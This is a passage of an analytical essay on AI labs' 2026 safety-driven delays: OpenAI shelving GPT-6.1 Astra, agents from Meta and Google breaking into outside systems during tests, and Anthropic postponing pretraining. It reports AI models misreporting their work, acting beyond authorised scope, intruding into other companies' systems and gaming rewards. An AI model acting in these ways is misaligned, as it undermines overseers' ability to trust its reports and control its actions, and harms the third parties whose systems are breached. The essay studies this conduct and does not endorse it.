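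An incident plainly triggered that pause, but OpenAI based its other big decision of the month on its own tests. On 28 September it said it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to put into ChatGPT and its coding tool Codex in October. The new model was better than its predecessor at persisting with hard tasks but also more deceptive. It sometimes misreported what it had done, and it went beyond the tasks people had authorised without checking with them. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar in terms of staying within scope and authorisation" (Rai, 2026, *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*).

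OpenAI's cancellation of the GPT-6.1 Astra debut is the year's clearest case of safety staff changing a decision. NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Cancels GPT-6.1 Astra Debut After Tests Flag Safety Concerns*, citing the Wall Street Journal, reports that researchers flagged the model's behaviour. The head of safety explained the decision publicly. OpenAI announced it just before its annual developer conference, on the day Anthropic launched a rival model.

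OpenAI also had selfish reasons to hold GPT-6.1 Astra back. A model that lies about its work is a bad product, and one that exceeds its instructions could cause another Hugging Face attack, this time with a customer's account. A Senate hearing on rogue AI agents was due that week, and Florida's attorney general was asking a court to stop OpenAI from releasing new models without outside safety checks. Safety staff may therefore have met little resistance, but without their tests OpenAI might not have known about the model's flaws before selling it.

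OpenAI kept the underlying model for more reinforcement learning and sold a smaller model of the same generation, GPT-6.1 Sol. On 17 November it released GPT-6.2 Astra, between two and a half and seven weeks after its predecessor's planned October launch. The new model reached the Critical level for cyber capability and High for biology and chemistry. It was also OpenAI's first public model rated High for self-improvement, according to InfoCity's *OpenAI представила флагманские модели GPT-6.2 Astra и Sol* (2026). Self-improvement was the capability that had worried the signatories in July.

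OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra with stricter filters on dangerous requests and more monitoring. CoinGape's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol With Major AI Performance Upgrades* reported that the company blocked some high-risk cybersecurity requests, planned to let approved defenders make them through a separate programme, and improved its detection of unauthorised actions. These safeguards limit the damage a misbehaving model can do, but they don't show that the model has stopped misbehaving. OpenAI's launch announcement, *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, led with better results and a 20% price cut.

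OpenAI needed a new model by then, because a longer delay would have left it further behind Anthropic and Google. Mynavi News' *OpenAI、GPT-6.2の第1弾「Astra」「Sol」を発表 トークン効率を高め性能も向上* (2026) gives scores on an index of general ability by the testing company Artificial Analysis. OpenAI's Astra model from September scored about 57, compared with 65 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and 60 for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon. The new GPT-6.2 Astra scored 62.

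### What Meta, Google and xAI did

Meta has much weaker ties to the safety community than OpenAI or Anthropic, but in September Zuckerberg said it had delayed a Muse model over safety and security concerns. In August, Meta had disclosed that its Muse AI broke into another company's systems during a badly configured test. Zuckerberg's statement is the main evidence for why Meta delayed the model, and he could worry about a model that breaks into other companies' systems without sharing the safety community's fears.

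Google has much closer ties, because it owns DeepMind. KTVU reported that on 18 September, after an inquiry from the Wall Street Journal, Google disclosed that its Gemini model had broken into three companies during a test in May. It then released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November, according to Freedom Bunker. Google may have paused some training of unreleased models privately, which its releases wouldn't show. Musk's xAI also kept going and released Grok 4.7 shortly before OpenAI's November launch.

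Four companies had agents that broke into outside systems, and three of them announced a pause or a delay. The fourth, which has a large and long-established safety team, did not publicly announce either. Four companies are too few to prove much, but close ties to the safety community clearly weren't necessary for a delay. Those ties may matter more for what a lab does during the delay. OpenAI and Anthropic published long accounts of what had gone wrong and what they had changed, which outsiders can criticise and other labs can copy.

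### Anthropic's six-week delay

On 30 November Amodei announced that Anthropic had postponed pretraining of its next frontier model by at least six weeks, from November to January. The company wanted better protection for the model's weights (the learned numbers a thief would need) and better alignment. He said no safety or security incident had prompted the delay, nor any credible worry that one had occurred.

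Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that Anthropic had already moved dozens of technical staff to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards, mainly from pretraining, reinforcement learning and the teams that run finished models. More than 100 others were following, including some senior technical leaders. Anthropic had about 5,300 employees at the end of September, so 100 people are about 2% of its staff, but they must be a much larger share of the people who can train a frontier model.

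UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026) reported that smaller research projects continued, and that Amodei acknowledged they would recover some of the lost time. Anthropic also paused general releases of new frontier models until it was better at detecting misuse. But it had released Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on 9 November, so it had recent models to sell.

Amodei called six weeks very substantial because the leading American labs are rarely more than a few months apart. If Anthropic had a three-month lead, waiting six weeks would use up nearly half of it. But Anthropic may lose almost none of its lead if its rivals are also waiting for better safeguards or more chips.

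The announcement may not have been entirely new. Anthropic had said in its stock-market filing on 26 October that it had delayed pretraining a new model for more than a month. The blog Tech Trenches argued that this was the same delay Anthropic later announced, presented to investors as a risk before the listing and to everyone else as safety leadership afterwards. It also pointed out that outsiders had never seen the original schedule and would not see when training began. But it accepted that Anthropic had postponed something, because a false statement in a filing carries legal risk.

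If it was the same delay, Anthropic later gave a second reason for it. In October the company wanted to protect its weights and intellectual property from theft, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic IPO filing reveals month-long AI training pause and security failures* (2026). By the end of November it also wanted better alignment. Perhaps alignment had always been part of the plan but seemed less relevant to investors, or perhaps the company found a second use for time it had already set aside. In either case, it is unclear what Anthropic's alignment researchers had asked for.

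Anthropic's stock-market listing on 19 November, which raised about $81 billion, could have encouraged the company to make a show of caution. Index funds had to buy its shares on the day of Amodei's essay, so the rise in the share price that morning is poor evidence that investors liked the delay. Anthropic had also warned investors that pauses in training could postpone revenue and leave it behind competitors, which makes it less likely that the delay was intended to please them.

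In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz read the filing as an attempt to sound like a normal company. He thought Anthropic was playing down both the danger of AI and its own willingness to make sacrifices for safety. He also took the filing to mean that Anthropic would not pace development alone, apart from using embedded evaluators. About a month later, Anthropic announced a delay that no rival had agreed to match. The listing may therefore explain the timing and tone of Amodei's announcement better than it explains the delay.

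### Weighing the causes

Incidents best explain OpenAI's first stop in July, Anthropic's pauses over the summer and OpenAI's training pause in September. They had the quickest and broadest effect, influencing even Meta. But companies still had to work out what to do next. Someone had to build the monitors, check the training tasks and decide which research could safely restart, and labs without experienced safety and security staff would probably have used the time less well.

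Security was the main reason for Anthropic's big transfer of engineers in April, and at least part of the reason for its pretraining delay. Any company would protect its best model from thieves because the model is valuable, whatever the company thought about human extinction. Safety advocates want the same protection because thieves could remove the model's safeguards. Both motives lead to the same decision, so we can't tell from the decision which one was stronger.

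The influence of expected regulation is harder to assess. According to Rep. Lieu's office, members of Congress introduced an "AI Kill Switch Act" in July, after the Hugging Face attack. The Trump administration was also working out how to evaluate models before release when OpenAI told it about the Astra delay. A lab could reasonably hope that holding back a model voluntarily would earn it milder rules. But Trump rejected a slowdown in September, according to Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, and the labs continued to announce delays after that. The incidents also caused much of the political pressure, so any effect of expected regulation was partly an indirect effect of the incidents.

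Concern for its commercial reputation can give a lab reasons both to be careful and to play down danger. Anthropic told investors that a serious incident at any AI company could bring public backlash and sweeping regulation, according to Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*. But some of Anthropic's investors reportedly wanted Amodei to tone down his warnings, so presumably not all of them thought talking about danger was good for business. Mowshowitz wrote that Anthropic sometimes does the right thing even when it hurts the company in the near term, and sometimes doesn't, and that at other times circumstances limit its choices in ways that aren't obvious.

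Labs made some decisions after a finding by their own staff, and others to improve safety without naming an incident. Outsiders can check some of these decisions much better than others.

| Decision | What came first | Evidence that this changed the decision |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic discards three days of training, February | The model was gaming its rewards | Anthropic's word, six months later |
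| Anthropic freezes changes to training tasks, April | Faulty tasks, and accidental training on reasoning | Anthropic's word, with some unflattering details |
| OpenAI slows work on Astra, August | Tests could not rule out Critical cyber capability | A rule published in advance, and an announcement at the time |
| OpenAI shelves GPT-6.1 Astra, September | Tests found deception and unauthorised actions | A named safety official, and a planned launch that didn't happen |
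| Anthropic delays pretraining, autumn | A general wish for higher standards | Anthropic's word, and a legal filing that confirms a delay |

In the two OpenAI cases, an internal finding changed what the company did. Both findings came from formal tests the company had agreed to run before it knew the results, and in August there was also a written rule for what to do next. Tests with thresholds seem to have given safety staff more influence than the Superalignment team got from a promise and a famous leader. Friendship with capabilities researchers may have helped safety staff get the tests adopted, but neither company has described its decisions in enough detail to show that.

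Anthropic's next decision may be easier to check. Amodei said the company will extend its delay if it isn't satisfied with its progress by January. METR's staff inside the company could report whether the researchers responsible for alignment thought the model was ready to train, and whether anyone overruled them.
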